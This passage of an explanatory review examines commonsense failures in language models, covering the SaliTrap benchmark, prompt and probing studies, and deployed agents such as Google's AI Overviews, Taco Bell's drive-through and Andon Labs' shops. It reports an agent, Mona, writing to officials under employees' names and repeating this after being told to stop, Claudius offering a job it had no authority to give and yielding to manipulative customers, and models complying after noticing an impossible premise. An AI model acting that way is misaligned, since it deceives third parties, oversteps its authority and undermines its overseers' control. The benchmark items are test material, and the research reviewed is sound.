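4. If the solver failed and the wording was natural, the candidate went forward. If the solver failed but the wording was stilted, a rewriting model smoothed it. If the solver spotted the problem, the rewriting model disguised the problem better. Rewritten candidates went back to step 2.
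5. The program repeated the test five times, dropped candidates whose usual label had changed, and kept at most five versions of each underlying idea.

Every question is in the test because a model failed it, so the failure rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. The 1,145 questions may come from as few as 229 underlying ideas. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns as solver during construction and were later evaluated on the finished test, which put them at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the main judge and rewriter during construction.

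The process did not remove every odd question. The funnel question specifies that the outlet must stay open "in its factory-default state", a phrase no ordinary customer would write. The compass question describes a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss across a radius of two kilometres, about as strong as the field inside a hospital MRI scanner. It asks for the most economical navigation plan, so a model could reasonably suggest a map and landmarks without discussing the compass.

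### What the 12 models did

The judge received the correct explanation for each question and looked for the earliest sign that the model had recognised the problem. The first two results columns below are published rates, and the other two are calculated from them. Wu and colleagues' "hard fail" rate must include answers in which the model recognised the problem late, because the categories would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

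| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Noticed only after working on the task | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 10% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 13% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 9% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 11% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 7% | 22% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 9% | 24% |
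| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 17% | 42% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 9% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1% | 27.8% | 14% | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 12% | 47% |

The best model avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time, and all 12 models failed the same 207 questions. But every model except MiniMax M2.7 mentioned the problem in more than half of its answers, and GLM-5.1 mentioned it in about 70% of its failed answers. A lack of knowledge can't explain the failed answers that mentioned the problem, though it might explain those that didn't.

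Late recognition counts as a failure. An answer that calculates the number of trips and then warns the user that a funnel won't hold sand still fails. The judge also read any reasoning that a model displayed. DeepSeek R1 displays its reasoning in full, which may be why it has the highest share of late recognition.

On average, the models avoided 22% of the missing-prerequisite traps, 23% of the environmental ones and 31% of each of the other two kinds. GPT-5.5 was an exception and did best on missing prerequisites, avoiding 52.8% of them.

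SaliTrap has no feasible tasks for comparison. A model that objected to every request could score well, so the test can't measure whether a model objects only to infeasible tasks. Wu and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't show how the Claude Fable and GPT-6 models would do.

### The effect of added numbers

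When a question contained more numbers, models avoided fewer traps and more often identified the problem only after starting the calculation. This trend held for all four kinds of question and was steepest for those with missing prerequisites.

Wu and colleagues describe this as a competition between two signals. If μ is the strength of the evidence that the task is impossible and Λ is the combined pull of the numbers, then in their model

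P(avoids the trap) = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ − Λ))

Each added number with a pull of λ multiplies the odds of avoiding the trap by e^−λ. For example, if each number has a pull of 0.2, adding six multiplies the odds by 0.30, which reduces a 50% chance of avoiding it to about 23%.

The formula shows how a salient cue could outweigh knowledge the model has, but it isn't evidence that this happens, because it assumes that an added number never helps. The observed trend comes from comparing different questions, and those with more numbers may also be longer or have been through more rounds of disguise. A better test would add numbers to one question and change nothing else. The distance sweeps in *The Model Says Walk* are closer to that design, and in them Li and colleagues found that both the cue and the prerequisite shifted the decision.

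### Models that notice the problem and comply

Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2% of the cases where it had recognised the trap, and Kimi K2 in 81.8%. These figures exclude answers where the models recognised the trap and correctly declined. With those included, both models complied in about 56% of the answers that showed recognition, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

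The 56% is still high, but it doesn't show why the models complied. Wu and colleagues call the behaviour sycophantic, meaning that the model goes along with the user despite having the knowledge to object. But the funnel question is an explicit request for a number of trips, a total cost and a staffing schedule. A model that supplies them after raising the problem may have treated the request as an exercise. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by adding a sentence to the question saying that a crew is about to set off with the funnel.

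### Asking again without the task

To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four models had noticed the problem early but complied. They asked again in three ways. The hint warned that the task might contain an impossible premise and asked for a verdict on feasibility. The disclosure stated that the question was a trap and asked the model to find it. The bare question dropped the task and asked only about the underlying fact. The table gives the share of these failures that became correct:

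| Way of asking again | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 98.8% | 92.9% | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| Disclosure | 98.9% | 92.8% | 95.5% | 90.4% |
| Bare question | 96.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. This is hard to dispute for the answers they asked about again, but it was nearly certain beforehand because the models had already mentioned the problem in those answers. The researchers did not ask again about the answers that never mentioned the problem, where the models might lack the knowledge. Those made up 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 42% of DeepSeek R1's.

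The bare question may also have been too easy because it stated the impossibility in one sentence, so a model only had to agree. One published example of such a sentence is that a slotted spoon cannot hold liquid water.

An experiment with prompts provides better evidence about the answers that never mentioned the problem, because it covered all 1,145 questions. Wu and colleagues put one of three instructions before each question and tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro:

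| Instruction | GLM-5.1: avoided | GLM-5.1: hard fail | DeepSeek V4 Pro: avoided | DeepSeek V4 Pro: hard fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the physical prerequisites first | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a one-sentence verdict, then stop or continue | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Beware of a hidden impossible premise | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

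When told to check first, GLM-5.1 rarely carried out an impossible task without objecting, so it could evidently recognise most of the problems it had previously failed to raise. Objecting more often would not by itself raise the figures in the "avoided" column, because a pass also requires a sound explanation.

Even with the best instruction, GLM-5.1 still failed 43% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 57%. Most of the failed answers either raised the problem and carried on or declined without a sound explanation, and the published totals don't separate the two. The instruction that demanded a verdict was the least effective. Wu and colleagues suggest that its rigid format sometimes led the models to make a routine statement about feasibility that didn't affect the rest of the answer.

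### Making the model name the goal first

Jo tried to find out which part of a prompt fixes the car wash answer, running each of six prompts 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the car wash 100 metres away. One prompt used STAR, a template for preparing for job interviews, which makes the model describe the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
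| Question alone | 0 |
| Expert role | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and STAR template | 17 |
| Role, template and facts | 19 |
| Role, template, facts and further background | 20 |

Adding facts, including the car's model and that it was parked in the driveway, raised accuracy to only 30%, compared with 85% for the template, so missing information about where the car was can't be the main cause. With the template, the "task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three wrong ones.

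After each failure, Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the owner walked. When the model had received only the original question, it corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. This suggests that it had the knowledge, although the follow-up nearly states the answer. After failures with the template, the model corrected itself in only two of three cases. Jo argues that a structured argument for walking is harder to abandon, but three cases are too few to tell.

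Jo sorted the wrong answers into types that match some of the rival explanations. About 70% treated the question as only about distance. Another 20% added reasons such as saving fuel, and 10% acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One answer in this last group told the owner to drive the car through the wash bay after walking there.

With 20 trials, the 95% range runs from 62% to 97% for the template and from 12% to 54% for the facts. The template's advantage over the facts is statistically significant, but the differences among 17, 19 and 20 correct answers are not. Jo also tested only one question on one model.

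In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo put the same template into the prompt of InterviewMate, a commercial interview coaching service. The service's prompt was more than 60 lines long, and the original prompt, with the template, had about ten. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials and then in all 100 further trials. With the long prompt, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. Reasoning mode was off in all trials.

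Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which make the model more likely to state a conclusion before it reasons. In one manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. A user who reads only the first line of such an answer gets the wrong advice.

That example doesn't represent the main experiment well. With the first profile, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so they don't show correct reasoning that arrived too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate in an interview and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Either instruction could have changed how it interpreted the question or left too little room for the template. Jo did not remove the instructions one at a time, so the experiment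 can't show which of them caused the failures. The follow-up did not include the bare question, so it can't show how much of Sonnet 4.6's perfect score was due to the template.

The result still matters for deployed assistants. A prompt that works in a short test may fail when it is part of the assistant's full instructions, so developers have to test the two together.

### Likelier answers are easier

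*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers a general reason why a short distance would make a model so likely to answer "walk". Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text, so they should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with only one correct answer. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and somewhat better when the input is likely text.

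The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last factor is how common an answer is regardless of the question's details. Suppose "walk" is 20 times as common as "drive" for short trips, and the mention of a car wash favours "drive" by a factor of ten. "Walk" is still twice as likely. On this account, the model has the relevant knowledge but gives it too little weight.

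McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in which probability should be irrelevant, including simple ciphers, reversing lists of words and counting letters. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Likely or common case | Unlikely or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher, by probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words, by probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
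| Translating into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a cipher, by probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. When asked to decode a sentence by shifting each letter 12 places, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct sentence said that something had not exactly been planned from the beginning. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13 places, which is over 100 times more common online.

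One objection is that assistants also go through later training, which McCoy and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis. They argued that next-word prediction makes up much more of the training and probably has more influence. OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason, so o1 provided a partial test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did much better than earlier models but kept the same pattern. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

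The effect of rare tasks was weaker. The o1 model did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, and differed only when the researchers made some of them harder. For example, it did worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order when all the words began with the same letter. For acronyms, o1 was almost perfect on both versions but wrote far more reasoning for the rare one, so longer reasoning can evidently make up for a task's rarity.

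People also find a meaningful sentence easier to remember and copy than a jumble of words, so an effect of probability isn't unique to systems that predict text. Ciphers are also very different from everyday advice, so the distance sweeps in *The Model Says Walk* are more relevant. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to a nearby car wash, and the only one with almost no preference for walking to a nearby coffee shop. That fits the statistical account, but the experiment did not measure how often such answers appear in training data.

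### Stating a concept and applying it

A model that can state a fact may still be unable to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and named it after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a blank in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly judges that the word doesn't rhyme.

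The researchers argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. They define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without understanding the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone correctly but gets other questions about the same concept wrong. If models can do this, passing a human exam is not good evidence that they understand the material.

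One study asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as a sign of understanding. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Models that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples, write an example that met given requirements, or edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

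The 0.55 corresponds to an actual error rate of about 28%, not 55%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that guessing between yes and no, which is right half the time, would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, but the researchers describe doubling only for tasks where guessing is right half the time, so the 40% figures appear to be ordinary error rates.

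The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, which contradicts the assumption behind the keystones. Nobody gave the same tasks to people, so nobody knows how much of the gap between defining and applying is peculiar to models. Some of the tasks may also have been debatable. For psychological biases, the models classified 40 responses from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are overreacting, and hired behavioural scientists supplied the correct labels.

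A separate test avoids some of these problems by comparing a model's own answers. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a new query whether the item was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2% of the time. Reasoning models were generally more consistent, but not always better at applying concepts. DeepSeek R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek V3, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3.

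These models date from early 2025 or before, and sonnets and game theory aren't everyday common sense, but the distinction between stating a fact and applying it is still relevant to SaliTrap. When a model agrees that a slotted spoon can't hold water, that is like giving a correct definition. It doesn't prove that the model could have applied the fact unaided while planning a delivery.

Some questions also require several facts. In *Beyond Surface Simplicity* (2025), Lian, Sun and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by how many facts a model had to add to reach the answer. They had Llama 3.1 8B write several chains of reasoning for each question, kept the correct one with the fewest facts, and counted the facts that weren't already in the question. On CommonsenseQA, Llama scored 84.1% on the third of the questions that needed the fewest added facts and 59.3% on the third that needed the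 most. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.3% to 67.7%.

A drop like this suggests that the models have difficulty combining facts, but they are also more likely to lack a needed fact when a question requires more of them. Both models are small and were already old when the study appeared.

### Looking inside the model

All these studies infer what a model knows from what it writes. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal activity of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state at the last token whether an unstated prerequisite applied or an edit had removed it.

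The probe was right on 94.5% of scenarios left out of its training for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of its signal barely predicted how strongly a model favoured the correct action, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.22. The researchers conclude that the models represent the prerequisite but don't reliably use it when deciding.

The probe may have picked up differences in length or wording rather than in the prerequisite. Its scenarios appear to be an earlier selection from HOB, where most pairs differ in all three. They share the name CORE-100 with the pairs that human raters checked for *The Model Says Walk*, but they cover 20 combinations of cue and prerequisite, while the checked set covers 15.

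The researchers also tried to change the models' decisions directly, using activation patching. They ran a version of the question that stated the prerequisite, copied the hidden state at the last token, and inserted it while the model processed the version that left the prerequisite unstated. They measured the result as the difference in log-probability between the correct action and the tempting one.

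| Model and version | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prerequisite applies | +1.40 | +7.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, prerequisite removed | +1.66 | +0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prerequisite applies | +0.49 | +0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prerequisite removed | +0.05 | +0.07 |

For Qwen3-14B, a difference of 1.40 means odds of about 4 to 1 for the correct action, and 7.78 means about 2,400 to 1. The copied state hardly pushed the model towards driving where the prerequisite didn't apply, which suggests that Qwen3-14B combined the inserted information with the rest of the question rather than simply copying the answer "drive".

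In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure had almost no effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has the information but doesn't use it when deciding. The probe may equally have found a difference in wording that was irrelevant to the decision, or the information may sit in other layers. Both models favoured the correct action on average before patching, so the averages don't show how many wrong decisions the procedure reversed. The experiment is an interesting start, but opposite results from two models can't support the general claim in the title.

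### When longer reasoning helps

Li, Krishnan and Padman also gave four models between 256 and 16,384 tokens for reasoning. They report that reasoning mode made the models apply prerequisites almost everywhere, and that accuracy fell to 22% or less where the prerequisite had been removed. They report similar harm from four prompts that asked for steps or conditions.

This result is probably not reliable. One model judge, Qwen3-32B, graded all the answers, and *The Model Says Walk* shows that a judge with notes on the prerequisite can mark as wrong nearly every correct answer to the version without the prerequisite. On the checked pairs, where a program read the choices, DeepSeek R1 was right about 88% of the time when the prerequisite had been removed, even though it always reasons before answering. Three of the same prompts also made little difference on those pairs.

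The results for questions where the prerequisite applied are less open to this doubt, because the judge with notes graded such answers correctly in that test. Extra reasoning changed accuracy on these questions by no more than five points, perhaps because the models already got 82% to 91% of them right without it.

Reasoning can help more where models do worse, as it did for Grok-4-1 on the car wash question, but it made little difference overall on BrainBench. Jo's trials suggest that the content and position of the written steps matter more than their length. A single line about getting the car to the car wash was enough when it came before the recommendation, whereas a full analysis after "Walk" doesn't help anyone who stops reading there.

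## Failures reported from deployed assistants and agents

The failures described so far happened in tests, where nobody acted on the wrong answers. Companies have also put language models into search engines, restaurants and shops, and reports from these places describe the consequences of the models' mistakes. The cause is usually harder to establish than in an experiment, because an absurd result may come from poor commonsense reasoning or from a bad web page, a misheard word, a missing tool or a customer's trick.

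### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes in reply to a search. Users soon found absurd ones. Fortune (2024) reports that one overview recommended mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep the cheese on a pizza. Others recommended eating rocks for their minerals and described running with scissors as good cardio exercise.

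Most adults would immediately reject putting glue on pizza, because glue isn't food. The label "non-toxic" only means that swallowing a little is unlikely to do harm.

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from later that month, attributes these errors largely to the pages the system found. The system summarises search results, and Google designed it to show only information that top results support. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed it, so the search found a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, some of the answers came from joke comments about ten years old.

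Retrieval therefore supplied the bad material in both cases, but the model still presented it as advice. A person who found the same forum comment would have known from its recommendation that it was a joke, so the glue answer is a commonsense failure as well as a retrieval fault. Requiring the system to stick to its sources may have contributed. This makes it less likely to invent things, but may also make it less likely to reject a source that makes no sense.

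Google had tested the feature through red teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail), on samples of typical queries and on a share of live searches. Google explains that millions of people then typed in new searches, some of them nonsensical and apparently intended to produce errors. This plausibly explains the answer about rocks, since a sample of typical queries won't contain a question that almost nobody has asked. It is less convincing as an explanation for the answer about glue. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* points out that how to get cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question, and that the old search engine handled it well.

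Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. The system became better at detecting nonsensical queries, used less satire and forum material, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. These changes mostly affect which questions get an overview and which pages the model draws on. They would not help the model recognise a joke in the pages it still uses, and Fortune reported in June that the glue advice was still appearing.

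### How accurate the overviews were in 2026

The AI company Oumi has since tested the feature for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the feature used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%.

The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions, so the results are weak evidence about common sense. For example, one question was when Bob Marley's former home became a museum, which nobody could work out from everyday knowledge. The overview gave 1987 instead of the correct year, 1986. razomua.media reports that two of the three pages the overview cited didn't contain the date and that the third, from Wikipedia, gave two different years. The overviews also became harder to check, because the cited pages failed to support 37% of correct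 answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3.

In The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a Google spokesperson objects that SimpleQA is full of errors, that Oumi used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. The first two objections matter more as scores rise. At 91% accuracy, only nine points of error remain, and if 3% of the benchmark's answers were wrong, they could account for a third of those errors. The six-point improvement is more reliable because the same faulty answers would have affected both rounds.

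The third objection undermines a widely repeated estimate. Search Engine Land applies the error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concludes that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Google handles about 570 million searches an hour at that rate, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The calculation is valid only if every search produces an overview and is as difficult as a SimpleQA question. The test also did not compare overviews with ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too, and did not cover later Gemini models.

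### Taco Bell's drive-throughs

By August 2025, Taco Bell had installed a voice ordering system at more than 500 drive-throughs. In a video that spread widely, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. A cashier would have understood that nobody wants that much water and that the customer was joking or wanted attention. Cyber Daily's *Taco Bell weighs up AI rollback as drive-through ordering delivers mixed results* (2025) reports that he did it to force a human to take over.

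Accounts differ on what the system did next. Briefly's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* quotes the BBC as writing that the customer "seemingly crashed the system". Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) describes the system as processing such orders, but BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* reports that the order failed and an employee stepped in.

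This was a failure if the software accepted the order, since no restaurant could fill it and no car could carry it. If the software instead passed the customer to an employee, it did roughly what a sensible cashier would do with a strange request. A limit on quantities would also prevent such orders without requiring any common sense.

Jalopnik's *18,000 Waters In One Order Causes Taco Bell To Pause AI Drive-Through* describes another video, in which the system asked a customer what he wanted to drink with his large Mountain Dew. Jalopnik treats this as trolling too, but ordering a soft drink is normal. The model may have failed to notice that its question was redundant, the speech recogniser may have missed the words "Mountain Dew", or a fixed script may have offered a drink with every order. The video doesn't show which of these happened. An investigator would need the recogniser's transcript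 and the order as the system recorded it.

Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the system sometimes let him down and sometimes surprised him. The company began advising its restaurants to monitor the system closely and to have staff take orders at busy times.

### Project Vend

Unlike taking a single order, running a shop requires consistent decisions over weeks. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment.

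The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves at its request. Its instructions, which the programmer Willison reprints in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit from popular products and to avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and describes these errors, among others:

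| What Claudius did | What a shopkeeper would have noticed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Told a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink, that it would keep the request in mind | The six-pack cost $15 online | Judgment about prices |
| Sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held it for free | Few people would pay | Judgment about stock |
| Gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount | Almost every customer was an employee | Judgment about prices |
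| Quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them below cost | It needed to know the cost first | Missing tools and procedure |
| Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist | The account details needed checking | Invented fact |
| Handed out discount codes and free goods to people who pressed for them | The customers were testing how much they could get | Manipulation |

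The Coke Zero sales and the staff discount are the best evidence of poor judgment, because customers pointed out the relevant fact and Claudius didn't change its behavior for long. With a 25% discount, a shop has to set its prices at least a third above cost to break even. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

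That relapse may partly be a memory problem, because the shop's full history was too long for Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, and Claude had to rely on its notes. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it grant requests too readily. This resembles the behavior of the models in Wu and colleagues' study that detected a problem but complied anyway.

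Other behaviour is hard to classify. On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The promise contradicted common sense, since a computer program can't wear a blazer. But Anthropic could not determine what had triggered the episode, and the set-up included misleading information, such as a description of the messaging system as email.

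### Better tools and a second manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The inventory system now always displayed what each item had cost. The agent also got a web browser, customer-tracking software and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London.

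Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, which suggests that the model had sold below cost partly because it lacked information and a routine. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model, tools and instructions all changed and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

Anthropic added a second agent, called Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credit, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as Claudius, the first agent, and shared many of its weaknesses.

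Claudius still made several errors of judgment about people. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. The plan had an unstated prerequisite, knowing whom to message, just as washing a car at a car wash requires having the car there. Claudius also offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which it had no authority to do. The wage was below California's minimum, but not knowing a legal minimum is a factual error rather than a commonsense one.

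Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that a colleague named Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The employee had manipulated the model, but the model had also confused choosing a name for the chief executive with choosing who would hold the job.

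The agents were also ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until someone told them about a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Most adults have never heard of this law, so calling this a failure of common sense would be unfair.

Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Fewer customers would try this in an ordinary shop, but a few are enough to cause losses. The vending machine soon proved too small a test, according to Fortune (2026), and Andon Labs then had agents run whole shops and cafés.

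### The café and shop of 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two larger businesses. At the Andon Café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, orders stock and hires staff, while human baristas make the coffee. AP (2026) reports that it started with a budget of just over $21,000. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and an initial $100,000. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

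Mona's food orders show clear failures of commonsense reasoning. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of them. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly.

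Buying eggs makes sense only if the kitchen can cook them, an unstated requirement. If nobody had told the agent what equipment the kitchen had, it lacked information as well as common sense, but a manager would have asked before buying ten dozen eggs. Missing information is a weaker excuse for the tomatoes. Canned tomatoes keep longer than fresh ones, but they are soft and wet, and most people know that they are a poor substitute for fresh slices in a sandwich.

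Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the ordering problems probably arose because earlier orders drop out of the agent's limited context window. This could explain duplicate orders, but not the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which were unsuitable the first time. The quantities also look worse given the café's later sales. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. At that rate, with one napkin per purchase, 6,000 napkins would last more than 600 days.

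Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of the street outside the café, although it had never seen the street. The police returned the sketch for revision. Willison objects that such mistakes waste the time of people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, including suppliers who receive emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona needs to correct an order. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, and did so again under a colleague's name after being told to stop. Mona's reason was that officials would answer a human faster. This was dishonest and broke an instruction, but it doesn't reflect a lack of common sense.

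Decisions about staff are harder to judge. According to *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received. One came from an employee of the San Francisco shop who wanted to attend a friend's graduation the next day. Nobody could cover the shift and the employee was willing to work, but Luna insisted on granting the leave, and the shop closed for the day. An owner might call this bad business, but a generous manager could make the same choice.

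Luna also let an employee who was saving for a car work every day for a month. Local law forbids this, and people at Andon Labs had to intervene. Most managers would have realised that a month without a day off was too much, even if they didn't know the exact legal limit.

In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier but didn't apply it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna's main failure was not remembering its policy, although a human manager wouldn't need a written policy to see that 17 late arrivals were a problem. Stan describes months of escalating warnings and extra training before the dismissal, while Huxiu reports that Luna never issued a formal warning. Both could be true if the warnings were informal.

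Some of Luna's mistakes were errors of perception. When a reporter asked to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops, probably because of a speech recognition error. Luna completed the sale once the reporter explained. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. Both stories come from other outlets quoted in the Slashdot article, which also reports that the shop's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September.

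The losses are poor evidence that the agents lack common sense, because many new shops run by people lose money too. The two businesses also pay for every token their models process, and Tuutti reports that on many days the café spends at least as much on tokens as it takes in. Both agents work with people, and staff who quietly correct an agent's mistakes make it look more capable than it is. The San Francisco employee told a reporter that it was almost as if he were running the store and the AI had a checklist.

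### From case reports to error rates

Case reports can establish that a failure happens and what it leads to, such as a closed shop or a shelf of useless stock. They can't establish how often it happens. Suppose a system handles N requests and fails on a share p of them, and that users publicise a share r of the failures. The expected number of public reports is

R = N × p × r

*A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*, a United Nations University article, reports that Taco Bell's system had handled about 2 million orders. If two viral videos were the only public reports of failures and customers had posted one failure in 100, the failure rate would be 0.01%. If they had posted one in 10,000, it would be 1%. The videos fit either rate because nobody knows what share of failures customers post. That share is probably high for funny failures and close to zero for dull ones, such as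 a wrong side dish that the customer notices at home.

Some reported failures are fabricated. Google said that many of the 2024 screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. It advised people to check by running the searches themselves, but once Google changes the system, an outsider can't tell whether a missing answer was fixed or never existed.

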